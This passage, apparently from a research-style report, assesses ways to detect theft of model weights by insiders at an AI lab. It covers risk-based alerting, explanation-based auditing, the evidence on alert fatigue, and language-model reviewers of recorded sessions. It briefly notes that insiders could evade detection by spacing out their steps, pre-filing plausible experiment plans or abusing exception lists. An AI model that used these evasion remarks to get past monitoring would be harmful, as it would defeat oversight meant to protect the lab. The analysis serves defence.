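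### Ranking alerts by risk

Many security teams use a simpler technique, risk-based alerting, which gives each alert from existing tools a risk score using a few general rules and builds no baseline of individual behaviour. Companies that adopted it have reported large improvements, such as an 80% cut in alerts, but mostly at trade conferences. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out what they call the first systematic evaluation of the technique in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

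They turned practitioners' advice into three hypotheses about what makes an alert risky, added two of their own, and tested all five on eight sets of alerts. Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives each hypothesis's results for the time window in which it worked best.

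| Hypothesis | An alert is riskier if... | Mean AUROC | Datasets above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | the rule behind it has a high severity level | 0.72 | 6 of 8 |
| Accumulation | many alerts concern the same machine within a minute | 0.81 | 7 of 8 |
| Variety | several different rules fire for the same machine within an hour | 0.87 | 8 of 8 |
| Rarity | alerts of its type seldom occur within a day | 0.48 | 3 of 8 |
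| Irregularity | alerts of its type don't recur at regular intervals within a day | 0.57 | 5 of 8 |
| All five | the weighted average of the five scores is high | 0.92 | 8 of 8 |

To test the combination fairly, Uetz and colleagues set its weights for each dataset using only the other seven. Variety received by far the most weight, about 44%. The hardest dataset had 44 true alerts among 9,186. An analyst who reviewed only the top 10% of the combined ranking would have seen 43 of the 44, compared with about 29 under a ranking by severity. In the next hardest dataset, the top 10% contained 50 of the 51 true alerts under the combined ranking and about eight under the severity ranking.

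These results are impressive for such simple arithmetic. But the top 10% of the hardest dataset is about 919 alerts, so roughly 95% of the alerts the analyst read would still have been false.

Rarity alone did not beat chance on the eight datasets (p = 0.63), which is surprising because discounting common flags helped so much in Canale's simulation. The combination did about as well without rarity and irregularity as with them. Uetz and colleagues explain that one attack can set off thousands of identical alerts. In one dataset, web-server errors from an attack came in two short bursts but made up 31% of all alerts, so they looked common. A researcher who copies one file wouldn't set off so many alerts, so rarity might work better in that case. Canale also used rarity only to adjust other evidence, which seems the safer way for a lab to use it.

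The datasets limit how well the results apply to a lab. Only one contains real work, from a company's servers, and its attack was simulated. The rest come from testbeds with simulated users. Four of the datasets cover less than two hours, and in one of those, 98% of the alerts were true. But the short datasets didn't inflate the mean AUROC, which rose to 0.99 without them.

A bigger concern is that most of the simulated attackers broke in from outside, gained extra privileges, installed hidden access and stole data, setting off several different rules in quick succession. Scoring by variety favours that pattern. A researcher who misuses access they already have may set off one rule or none. Uetz and colleagues also point out that attackers could wait longer between steps so that the alerts no longer fall within the same period.

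They also did not test the ranking on people. They assumed that every alert takes the same time to check, and left it to future studies to test whether analysts trust the order and feel less fatigued.

The best results used alerts from both before and after the one being scored, so the system has to wait about 30 minutes before it can rank an alert. Using only earlier alerts lowered the mean AUROC to 0.75. The delay is a drawback for live defence, but it matters less for a lab that reviews recorded sessions the next morning.

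### Why researchers are hard to baseline

Behaviour analytics works best on people who do similar things every day. An accounts clerk who opens 40 invoices each morning gives the software a steady baseline. A researcher may compare two versions of a model one week, measure its internal activity the next and write a paper the week after, so the project may be over before the software has learned what is normal.

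If each of the example lab's 200 researchers starts a new line of work every four weeks, and the first two sessions of that work look unusual, the software will raise roughly 5,000 false flags a year. That is a false-positive rate of 10%, even if nothing else the researchers do looks unusual. The four weeks and the two sessions are guesses, and no published study seems to have measured how often behaviour analytics wrongly flags AI researchers.

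Large transfers are also a normal part of the work. A researcher who converts a model to a more compact number format has to read every weight file and write a smaller copy. Up to that point, the session looks just like the start of a theft. Data volume is therefore a poor feature by itself, and the lab should also record where the copy went and whether anyone later moved it.

Hospitals have a similar problem with trainees. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, note that residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week. In their study, grouping staff by which patients' records they opened predicted legitimate access better than official departments did. One such group, in psychiatric care, included the medical students on rotation there that week. A lab could form peer groups from the models and datasets that people currently use, and update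 them often. Each group would be small, though, which would make its baseline unreliable.

The lab could also build a baseline for each model instead of each researcher, since a model's weights are probably moved in more regular patterns than researchers work. In Canale's simulation, every method with a tolerable number of false alarms at first missed bulk theft that was visible in only one log, such as someone reading a whole database table. Canale then added a baseline for how much each account normally read from each table at each hour of the day, and found 29 of the 39 cases with no extra false alarms. When the baseline didn't include the hour, the software raised alerts on nightly backups. Canale designed this fix after seeing which attacks the methods had missed, so it may do less well on new ones.

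### Clearing sessions that have a documented reason

Fabbri and LeFevre looked for a documented reason for each access to hospital records, instead of the usual search for anomalies, so that investigators could concentrate on accesses without one. If a doctor opened Alice's record and the appointments table shows that Alice had an appointment with that doctor, the software can clear the access. It can also give the reason in one plain sentence, which isn't possible with most anomaly scores.

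Fabbri and LeFevre call a general reason of this kind an explanation template. It is a database query that traces a path from the patient, through other tables, to the employee who opened the record. A longer path might run from the patient to a doctor with whom they have an appointment, then to a nurse who works with that doctor. Administrators can write the templates, but Fabbri and LeFevre also developed algorithms to find common ones automatically.

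The method was tested on one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Simple templates for appointments, visits, documents and repeat accesses explained 90% of the accesses. Most of these were repeats by employees who had already opened the same record. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only 11% of first-time accesses, because hospital databases usually name the doctor in charge and not the nurses who assist. Adding groups of staff who work together raised the share of all accesses explained to over 94%.

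If 6% of accesses lacked an explanation, investigators would still have about 270,000 a week to review. The predefined rules at Vanderbilt's hospital flag only about 1.7% of accesses, according to figures from Yan and colleagues. The Michigan method leaves a larger share to check but can expose misconduct that no rule covers. Many of its unexplained accesses came from staff who work across the whole hospital, such as nurses who help with intravenous lines, so better records would have explained more of them. Fabbri and Lefevre later added patients' diagnoses as a source of explanations in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2013). The method also became a commercial product. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) reports that it filters out 95–99% of accesses, though that is the developer's own figure.

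Clearing most accesses is useful only if the improper ones remain for review. To test this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. With suitably chosen groups, more than 90% of the first-time accesses that the software explained were real. But real snoopers look up colleagues, neighbours and celebrities rather than random patients, and the records could contain a good explanation for someone who snoops on a patient of their own department. The template for repeat accesses is even riskier, because it clears every repeat access by a snooper whose first one went undetected.

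An AI lab already has many of the records it would need, such as project assignments, access approvals, experiment plans and the schedule of computing jobs. For the session with the variable called "out", these might show why the researcher loaded the model and saved some measurements, but probably not why a file went to a shared folder. The software should therefore look for a reason for each sensitive action, especially each copy or transfer, and not clear the whole session because the researcher had permission to open the model.

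The two approaches would work well together. If documented reasons cleared 90% of the example lab's harmless flags and none of the harmful ones, about 50 harmless flags would remain each year alongside the 4.5 harmful ones, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 8%. Assuming that no harmful session gets cleared is generous, because a thief with an approved project could file a plausible experiment plan in advance. The lab should accept only reasons that someone other than the researcher confirmed before the session, and still send a random sample of cleared sessions to reviewers.

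## What is the evidence for alert fatigue in security operations centres?

Even if documented reasons cleared most of the false flags, more than nine in ten flagged sessions at the example lab would still be harmless. A reviewer who has cleared hundreds of them may start to clear the rest too quickly and miss a theft. Security staff call this alert fatigue, and usually discuss it in connection with security operations centres, the teams that monitor and investigate an organisation's security alerts.

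People use "alert fatigue" for at least four problems, each of which needs its own measurement and remedy. Rapid7's *What is Alert Fatigue in the Security Operations Center (SOC)?*, a definition from a security vendor, puts them all in one sentence: analysts face a high volume of alerts, many of them false or unimportant, which leads to slower responses, missed threats and burnout.

| Problem | What would measure it | What might help |
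|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts | The share of alerts that nobody has time to open | More staff or fewer alerts |
| Mostly harmless alerts | The share of opened alerts that turn out to be harmless | Better rules and more background information |
| Alert fatigue | The change in an analyst's speed or accuracy as harmless alerts accumulate | Breaks, rotation and feedback |
| Burnout | Questionnaires about exhaustion, and staff turnover | More varied work and more control over it |

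From here on, alert fatigue means only that analysts respond more slowly or less carefully because of long exposure to alerts that mostly need no action. A team can have too many alerts, or mostly harmless ones, without having alert fatigue. Two analysts who receive alerts about 1,000 real attacks a day have too many alerts, but few harmless ones. A large team might open every alert, find 99% of them harmless and still treat the next one carefully. Hiring would help the two overworked analysts, but it might do little for a team that had stopped taking its alerts seriously.

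### Are most alerts false?

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven operations centres about their alerts. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Respondents gave very different figures for how many alerts were real; one said one in 100, and another said 50 in 200. The 99% in the title is a single lead analyst's figure for one centre.

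The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two different things. A false alarm is an alert with no security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports the behaviour it was written to catch, but the behaviour is legitimate. One manager's example was a rule that reports outdated versions of Java. The rule works as intended, but it generates many alerts because many companies knowingly run old versions.

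The two can be hard to tell apart. The same manager had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called something like a "drop table", which is also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The rule had matched the words it was written to detect, but nobody had done anything that resembled an attack.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most alerts called false positives are benign triggers. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody counted the alerts, and the evidence comes mainly from the manager with the Java example and one incident responder, who said from experience that benign triggers were very common. The researchers recruited through senior managers they already had links with, and most of the seven centres were in the UK and worked in the security industry. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere.

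In earlier interviews for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, 15 of 18 analysts and managers said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's summary says that none of the 18 considered them a major issue, but its table shows that 12.5% of analysts and 20% of managers named a high false-positive rate as a problem. Many more, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, complained that they couldn't see everything on their own network.

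Both sets of interviews can be right, because false positives can be constant without being a serious problem. All of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees correct false positives by hand as they find them, a process they call tuning. If tuning works, the remaining harmless alerts may be numerous but quick to close. However, one manager said that eliminating every false positive would mean missing some real attacks.

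The interviewees also worked in different settings. Ten of the 21 people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for outsourced centres that monitor other companies, compared with five of the 18 Kokulu and colleagues interviewed. Outsourced analysts often know little about a customer's network, so they take longer to rule out a harmless alert. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company.

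The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers probably explains less of the disagreement than it seems to, because Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which would include many benign triggers. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) finds a similar split in the wider literature, with some research treating missed threats as the main weakness of operations centres and other research blaming unnecessary work from imprecise rules.

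Neither set of interviews measured alert fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said they had little respect for alerts that came without an explanation, which could lead to careless responses. But some described the opposite pressure on analysts at outsourced centres, who pass too many alarms on to customers because they are afraid of missing something and looking incompetent.

### A count from one working centre

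*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, published by Yang, Chen and colleagues in 2024, provides the kind of count that the interviews lacked. It analyses 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person security team protects more than 17,000 users. It is the source of the 0.01% figure that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the share of alerts linked to true attacks.

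From December 2020, the centre automatically blocked the sources of some alerts. That dealt with 45% of the roughly 25,000 alerts a day and left about 13,800 for its nine staff. Even if all nine had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert, so they can't have investigated each one separately.

Yang and colleagues worked with two of the centre's analysts to find out what had caused the alerts. At least 49% of all alerts in this period were benign triggers, 27% were attacks that the system had blocked, and 24% had no clear explanation. Judging by the figures, about 57% of the alerts left for people were benign triggers and nearly all the rest were unexplained. This supports Alahmadi and colleagues' conclusion, at least for one centre.

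Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts in this period came from true attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single intrusion. The other two successful attacks that left alerts produced the remaining 13.

The large intrusion took place one night in November 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, but an analyst didn't block the server until 07:11. Staffing is a simpler explanation for the delay than alert fatigue, because the centre operates around the clock but has fewer people at night. In two decades of incident reports, it discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m., and more on Mondays than on any other day.

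Analysts also miss attacks that never raise an alert. Of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four did not appear in the network alerts. Account owners noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the other two. Even attentive analysts would have missed all four if they had relied on the alerts alone.

Benign triggers took a lot of work to identify. Penetration tests by outside companies caused 2.7 million alerts, and logging failures and new equipment caused about another 2.7 million. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and hadn't documented.

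Yang and colleagues counted the alerts and how many were harmless, but did not measure whether analysts became slower or less careful as they saw more of them. The centre runs an unusually open network so that researchers around the world can connect, and the data excludes alerts from individual computers. A company with a closed network might have a very different mix of alerts.

### Surveys of ignored alerts

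Vendors often publish figures for the share of alerts that nobody investigates. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the research company ViB for Prophet Security, which sells AI that investigates alerts. The 250 IT and security professionals surveyed said that, on average, their organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources, and that an investigation took about 75 minutes.

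These two averages are hard to reconcile at the busier organisations. More than a quarter of respondents reported over 500 alerts a day. Investigating 72% of 500 alerts at 75 minutes each would take 450 hours a day, or about 56 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Respondents may have counted a quick glance as an investigation in one answer but not in the other, or the busier organisations may leave far more than 28% of alerts uninvestigated.

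An alert left unopened for lack of time is evidence of too many alerts but not necessarily of fatigue, since analysts may have given the others their full attention. The headline says the number of "ignored" alerts is growing, but the article gives no earlier figure. In 2023, a survey of 2,000 analysts for Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, put the share of alerts that analysts couldn't deal with at 67%. The difference between 67% and 28% probably has more to do with whom the companies asked, and how, than with any improvement in three years.

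More worryingly, 60% of Prophet Security's respondents said an alert that nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. That figure may overstate the harm from uninvestigated alerts, because people who know that an attack happened can easily find an earlier alert that seems to have predicted it, and the company that paid for the survey sells a product to investigate every alert.

*AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) reports a survey by another vendor, Filigran, of 168 visitors to a London trade show in June 2026. Asked what wasted the most time, 26% chose false positives and low-priority alerts, and 25% chose checking whether risks were real. This is evidence that harmless alerts are a nuisance, but despite the article's headline, Filigran didn't ask whether analysts had become less careful.

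### Burnout

The best evidence on burnout comes from researchers who worked in operations centres themselves. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-year project in which an anthropologist trained five computer science students to observe workplaces from the inside. The students then took jobs in operations centres. The project covered two centres at universities and three at companies.

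The first student burned out within a few weeks. His job was to trace malware infections through 70 gigabytes of new logs a day. He handled at least 15 cases a day at about ten minutes each, which took two to three hours. That is far fewer than the thousands of alerts in the other studies, and nothing in the account suggests that most of the cases were false. The work was simply dull, because it needed intense focus but no creativity.

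Sundaramurthy and colleagues trace burnout to a cycle in which managers distrust analysts' skills and restrict what they may do, so the analysts follow fixed procedures, learn little and never earn more trust. Managers also have to justify the centre's budget, so they count closed tickets, which rewards analysts for finishing cases quickly instead of understanding them. One composite character in the paper passes difficult cases to a more senior team because he lacks the access to investigate them and is scored on how many cases he closes.

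That character would look fatigued to an outsider, but a break wouldn't change his behaviour, because he is responding sensibly to bad incentives. The researchers had more success with a simple tool that automatically gathered the basic facts of each malware case, cutting a ten-minute job to ten seconds. As a result, however, the manager gave the work to a compliance analyst who wasn't trained to do it and didn't want to.

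Surveys have also found burnout among security workers, but they provide less evidence about its causes. Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* reports that 71% of analysts in one survey felt burned out and 64% were considering a new job. The article gives repetitive manual tasks as the cause, but at least one vendor has since attributed the same 71% directly to alert fatigue.

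*Human Performance in Security Operations* (Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, 2025) used standard psychological questionnaires and found high work-related burnout in six of 19 respondents. But 18 of the 19 were heads of security recruited at a conference, and on average only about seven people answered each burnout question. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about the analysts who read alerts. *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, 2026) treats burnout as a mismatch between people's skills and the challenge of their work, which fits the bored student better than an explanation based on alert volume does.

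Burnout could still make analysts less careful. In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues say that burnout leads to poor judgements, but they state this as background to their fieldwork and did not measure it. Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn had no performance data either, and they say that researchers have no public dataset from operations centres with which to test the link between well-being and effectiveness.

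### Does exposure slow the response?

The evidence from hospitals is more direct. The security term is adapted from "alarm fatigue", which, according to Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained*, originally described nurses who had grown used to constantly beeping monitors. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues published a study of 36 nurses and 5,070 alarms at a children's hospital. They used video recordings to judge whether each alarm needed action and to time the nurses' responses. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

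This comes much closer to measuring fatigue than the security studies above, because it links each person's response to that person's recent exposure. It doesn't prove that the harmless alarms caused the delay. A nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also have more work to do, which would also slow the response. A slower response can also be a reasonable choice. If 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a nurse who finishes giving another patient medicine before checking the monitor may be using time well.

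None of the studies of operations centres described so far compared analysts' response times with their earlier exposure to harmless alerts. Reviews can't supply that comparison if the underlying studies didn't make it. According to Ndichu and colleagues, Tariq and colleagues' 2025 review of alert fatigue in *ACM Computing Surveys* organises research by how people and software share the work, from full automation to close collaboration. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* says research in the same journal identifies four structural categories of causes. These classifications can help a manager choose a remedy, but they don't show how much analysts' responses decline.

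Ndichu and colleagues' own survey, from May 2026, goes further and defines alert fatigue mathematically. It uses three quantities:

- uninvestigated rate = alerts on which nobody makes a decision / all alerts
- false-positive rate = harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious / all harmless alerts
- decline in decision quality = accuracy at the start of a shift − accuracy after time t

A centre has alert fatigue if any one of these exceeds a limit that it sets for itself. Severe fatigue often involves all three.

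By this definition, a centre that leaves 28% of its alerts unopened could have alert fatigue even if its analysts are fresh and accurate, because the rate of uninvestigated alerts mainly measures whether there are enough staff. The false-positive rate is also unusual because it counts the analyst's mistakes, not the software's. An analyst who correctly dismissed 10,000 harmless alerts would have a rate of zero. The definition therefore doesn't measure how many harmless alerts analysts see, even though seeing too many is supposed to cause alert fatigue.

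The decline in decision quality comes closest to fatigue in the strict sense. But accuracy can fall during a shift because of hunger, lack of sleep or the vigilance decrement, and an analyst who has grown careless over several months might perform equally badly at the start and end of each shift. Ndichu and colleagues cite the perceptions of people interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues, and similar reports from practitioners, as evidence that decision quality falls.

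An operations centre could run a better test with data it probably already has, since its software may well log when each alert arrived, when an analyst opened it and what the analyst decided. The centre could check whether analysts respond more slowly after closing more harmless alerts in the previous two hours, adjusting for the type of alert and the length of the queue. To separate the effect of harmless alerts from that of workload, it could randomly give some analysts a larger share of harmless alerts and others a larger share of equally long tasks that matter. It could also plant test alerts to measure whether accuracy suffered as well as speed.

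### The Target breach

Articles about alert fatigue often cite the 2013 attack on Target, an American retailer, in which criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector months earlier. The detector raised an alarm, and the security team in Bangalore passed it to the main team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

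Accounts differ on why Target's security team in Minneapolis did not act on the alerts. Splunk's *Preventing Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* says the alerts were lost among a large number of others. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues say only that the reasons are unknown. In March 2014, Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up.

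If Target's statement is accurate, somebody looked at the alarm and misjudged it. Long exposure to harmless alerts could have caused the mistake, but so could poor training, missing information or a vague alarm. To show that fatigue was responsible, investigators would need to know how many similar alarms the Minneapolis analysts had seen and whether they had handled earlier ones more carefully.

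Some known facts don't fit alert fatigue well. The Bangalore team did the first checks, so it probably saw more harmless alerts than Minneapolis did, yet it passed this one on. The detector had also been in place for only a few months, which gave people less time to get used to its alarms, though they may have distrusted it because it was new. The breach is good evidence that a company can pay for detection and still fail to respond, but it gives little support to any particular explanation of the failure.

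### What carries over to session review

The example lab would have far fewer alerts than an operations centre. One reviewer could easily handle the two flags per working day that a 1% false-positive rate would produce, but a 10% rate would produce about 20. Reading those transcripts at 23 minutes each would take nearly eight hours and leave no time to question anybody. Whether the lab had too many alerts would therefore depend on its software's false-positive rate.

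It is uncertain whether a long run of harmless flags would make reviewers slower or less careful. A nurse may hear dozens of alarms in two hours, while a session reviewer finishes about five transcripts, so reviewers have less chance to become numb to a repeated signal. But they would still learn over the months that flags almost never mean anything. The nurse study doesn't address this, because it covers only the effect of the previous two hours.

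Unlike nurses and most security analysts, reviewers may also treat flags leniently because they dislike questioning colleagues. At 500 flags a year, the lab's 200 researchers would each be flagged two or three times on average. This reluctance would look just like alert fatigue, but better software would only partly fix it. The lab could make the questions routine, for instance by sending a standard form to everyone whose session writes a large file, so that a question doesn't imply an accusation.

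The idea of a benign trigger applies well to session review, for instance when a rule flags a researcher who was converting a model to a smaller format. Reviewers should record such cases separately from real errors, because fixing an error takes a better rule, whereas handling a benign trigger takes better information, such as a note from the project lead that a conversion is due this week. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees spent a good deal of effort on strange network traffic because nobody had told the team about the new security tool that was producing it.

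Operations centres often deal with benign triggers by making exceptions. Yang and colleagues' centre keeps a list of machines whose alerts are safe to ignore, including services that may move large amounts of data around the network. A lab has to be more careful with such a list, because a researcher who wants to steal weights may know which machines are on it, or may even have asked for the exception, whereas an outside attacker may not know the list exists. The lab should give each exception an expiry date, limit it to a named destination and still review a random sample of the sessions it covers.

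Burnout may be the most predictable of the four problems. The student who burned out within weeks was handling about 15 cases a day, and a reviewer with 20 transcripts a day would have more cases, which would be longer and just as repetitive. One student's experience is a weak basis for a staffing plan, but the remedy that worked in his centre would also suit a lab. Software could collect the session's stated purpose, the project's approvals and the destination of each file before the reviewer opens the case, so that the reviewer only has to judge whether they fit together. Measuring reviewers by the number of sessions they closed would give them the same reason to rush that Sundaramurthy and colleagues found.

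A lab could look for fatigue in its own reviewers, but a small programme will detect only a large decline. If the lab plants 50 test sessions a year and reviewers catch 70% of those planted in the first six months, the rate would have to fall to about 45% in the second six months before the lab could be confident that the drop wasn't chance. Review times would give an earlier warning because every review produces one. If the median time for a flagged session falls from 25 minutes to eight while session length stays the same, the reviewers have either become much more skilled or stopped reading properly, and an auditor's spot checks should show which.

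## Can language models read the recordings instead?

Reviewers can be tired or careless, which is a good reason to hand some of the reading to software. Behaviour analytics uses only a few features of each session, such as the number of bytes written, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the commands themselves and compare them with the researcher's stated purpose. It could also read all 50,000 of the example lab's sessions, so coverage would no longer depend on how many reviewers the lab employs. It is much less certain how often the model would recognise a theft.

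### How a model reviews a session

A language model can read a notebook log directly because it is already text, but video needs a vision model, which accepts images. Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording*, the manual for a product that records remote desktops, lists the main settings an administrator chooses: how often the software samples a frame, what percentage of the pixels must change for a frame to count as changed, and how many frames go to the model in each batch.

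These settings can cause the model to miss commands. If the software samples one frame every five seconds, a command that stays on screen for three seconds may never reach the model. The pixel setting suits office work better than code, because a line of 60 characters in an ordinary font covers only about 0.6% of a high-definition screen. With a threshold of 1%, a researcher could type a command to copy the weights without the software registering a change. Giving the model a transcript instead of frames avoids both problems.

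A three-hour session may be too long for the model to process at once. If so, the software splits it into parts, and the model summarises each part and then combines the summaries. A badly placed split could separate the cell that defined the variable "out" from the line that wrote it to a shared folder, so the parts should overlap and the model should be able to search the whole transcript. Citrix's product can also analyse all of a user's recordings from one day together, which would help if a thief spread the copying over several sessions.

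The model can also label individual commands. Delinea's feature gives each command one or more high-level labels, which reviewers can use to filter sessions. At a lab, useful labels might include "loads weights", "writes file" and "opens network connection".

The next step is to compare the recording with what the user is supposed to be doing. Citrix lets the administrator enter the user's job and typical tasks, and describe up to ten suspicious behaviours in plain language. A model expands each description into a guide to what the behaviour looks like on screen, which the administrator can correct. A reasoning model, one that works through intermediate steps before answering, then searches the recording for that behaviour. A job description would be too broad for a lab, because nearly every researcher's job involves loading weights. The purpose of the session is more informative. If a researcher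 only needs averaged measurements, for example, a 40-gigabyte file would be suspicious.

Finally, the system either closes the session or escalates it to a person. Citrix links each finding to the moment in the recording and tags findings that are hard to tell from normal activity as "low confidence". It warns customers that a finding isn't proof that something did or did not happen. Both companies' manuals explain how to build such a system, but neither gives a detection rate, so readers can't tell from them whether it works.

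### Tests on security alerts

No published test appears to have measured how well a model detects misconduct in recorded privileged sessions. The nearest evidence comes from operations centres, where researchers have tested models on deciding whether to close or escalate alerts.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, divided the job among several AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as log searches. One agent works out what kind of alert has arrived, others gather evidence, and another writes the verdict. If any line of investigation looks suspicious, the system escalates the alert. The researchers tested it on investigations from real operations centres, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

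F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

CORTEX scored 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single model with the same tools and 0.61 for a model without tools. It used about 23,600 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) per alert, nearly six times as many as the single model with tools.

The false-positive rate also fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but Wei and colleagues calculate it from the alerts that the system did not escalate. Errors in that group would normally be missed attacks, so it is unclear what the figure measures. They don't report recall separately. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor. Parts of the system also barely need a language model. It escalates any SharePoint file alert with a risk score above 1,000, which a line of ordinary code could do.

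*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger test and clearly reports the missed attacks. The researchers replayed four days of logs from a simulated company under attack. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by the attack, and let it search the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. They then designed their own system, AIDA, which the table compares with three of the five.

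| Method | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with a few searches | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Three investigations and a majority vote | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| An answer, then questions to check it | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 33,942 |

The common methods often treated an empty search result as evidence of innocence. Across all five, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that found no records. Telling the model to review its own answer made its decisions worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. The methods also searched no more before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

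AIDA gives these jobs to separate agents. The first gathers evidence and gives a verdict. The second challenges that verdict using the evidence, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The third judges, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, and 99.3% of those it closed were harmless. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone scored almost as well as the full system (0.917 against 0.952, a difference that could be chance) and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better evidence gathering, and a lab could start with the first agent alone.

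The test was easier than it looks because, according to Tsegai and colleagues' own breakdown, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. With hindsight, escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Those 220 alerts came from noisy scans of a website. AIDA caught only one of the other five, and missed one of the two in which the attacker used a legitimate command to gain extra privileges. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a session in which a researcher copies one file has more in common with them than with the scans. AIDA did better in a second simulated attack that included data theft, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms.

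GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well miss fewer attacks. But attacks will still make up a much smaller share of what they review at a lab. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, the example lab would get about 590 false flags a year, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. The 99.3% figure for closed alerts would also mean little there, because a lab that closed every session unread would be right 99.99% of the time.

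The model also has more chances to be wrong about a whole session than about a single alert. Suppose the software splits each session into ten parts, each harmless part has a 1.2% chance of looking suspicious, and, as in CORTEX, one suspicious part is enough to escalate the session. About 11% of harmless sessions, or 5,600 a year, would then reach a reviewer. A lab should test the model against risk-based alerting on the same sessions, since simple scoring rules cost almost nothing to run.

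### Tests on insiders

*OrgForge-IT* (March 2026) is closer to a lab's problem because it tests models on misconduct by employees. It gave ten language models 51 days of records from a simulated company, including logins, file transfers, emails and chat messages. The scores cover two insiders, one disgruntled and one malicious. On different days, the malicious one copied files, compressed them and moved the archive to a cloud folder. All ten models identified both insiders and connected the steps of the theft.

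Eight of the ten models also flagged an innocent employee. The malicious insider had phoned this employee and then logged in to the employee's account from an unfamiliar device. These eight models detected the connection but still counted the strange login as evidence against the account's owner. The other two detected that the employee's normal work had continued on his usual devices that day. At a lab, the same mistake could lead security staff to suspend a researcher whose account someone had stolen.

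The models differed far more in their false alarms. Before either insider had done anything wrong, most models flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, while the worst flagged 39. Yet that model gave the same final verdicts as seven others, so a buyer who saw only the verdicts wouldn't learn how many people it had wrongly flagged.

Two insiders are too few to estimate recall, and the records contained hints that real logs rarely include. One field linked the last stage of the theft to the day it began, and others marked logins from unfamiliar devices. The test also didn't include anyone who knew a model would read the records and tried to fool it.

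Other tests use the CERT dataset, whose employees are invented. According to Ndichu and colleagues, Audit-LLM, a system of cooperating models, produced 40% fewer false positives on CERT than a single model did. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* warns that scores on different releases of CERT aren't directly comparable. None of these tests used recordings of people at work.

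### The cost of reading 150,000 hours

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token. Tsegai and colleagues paid about $0.109 for the 33,942 tokens that AIDA used on an average alert, or $3.21 per million tokens. The table applies that price to the example lab.

The transcript estimate uses 270 cell runs per session, each with about 500 tokens of code and output, plus 15,000 tokens for the stated purpose and the model's instructions. The video estimate uses 1,000 tokens per frame. Both token counts are guesses.

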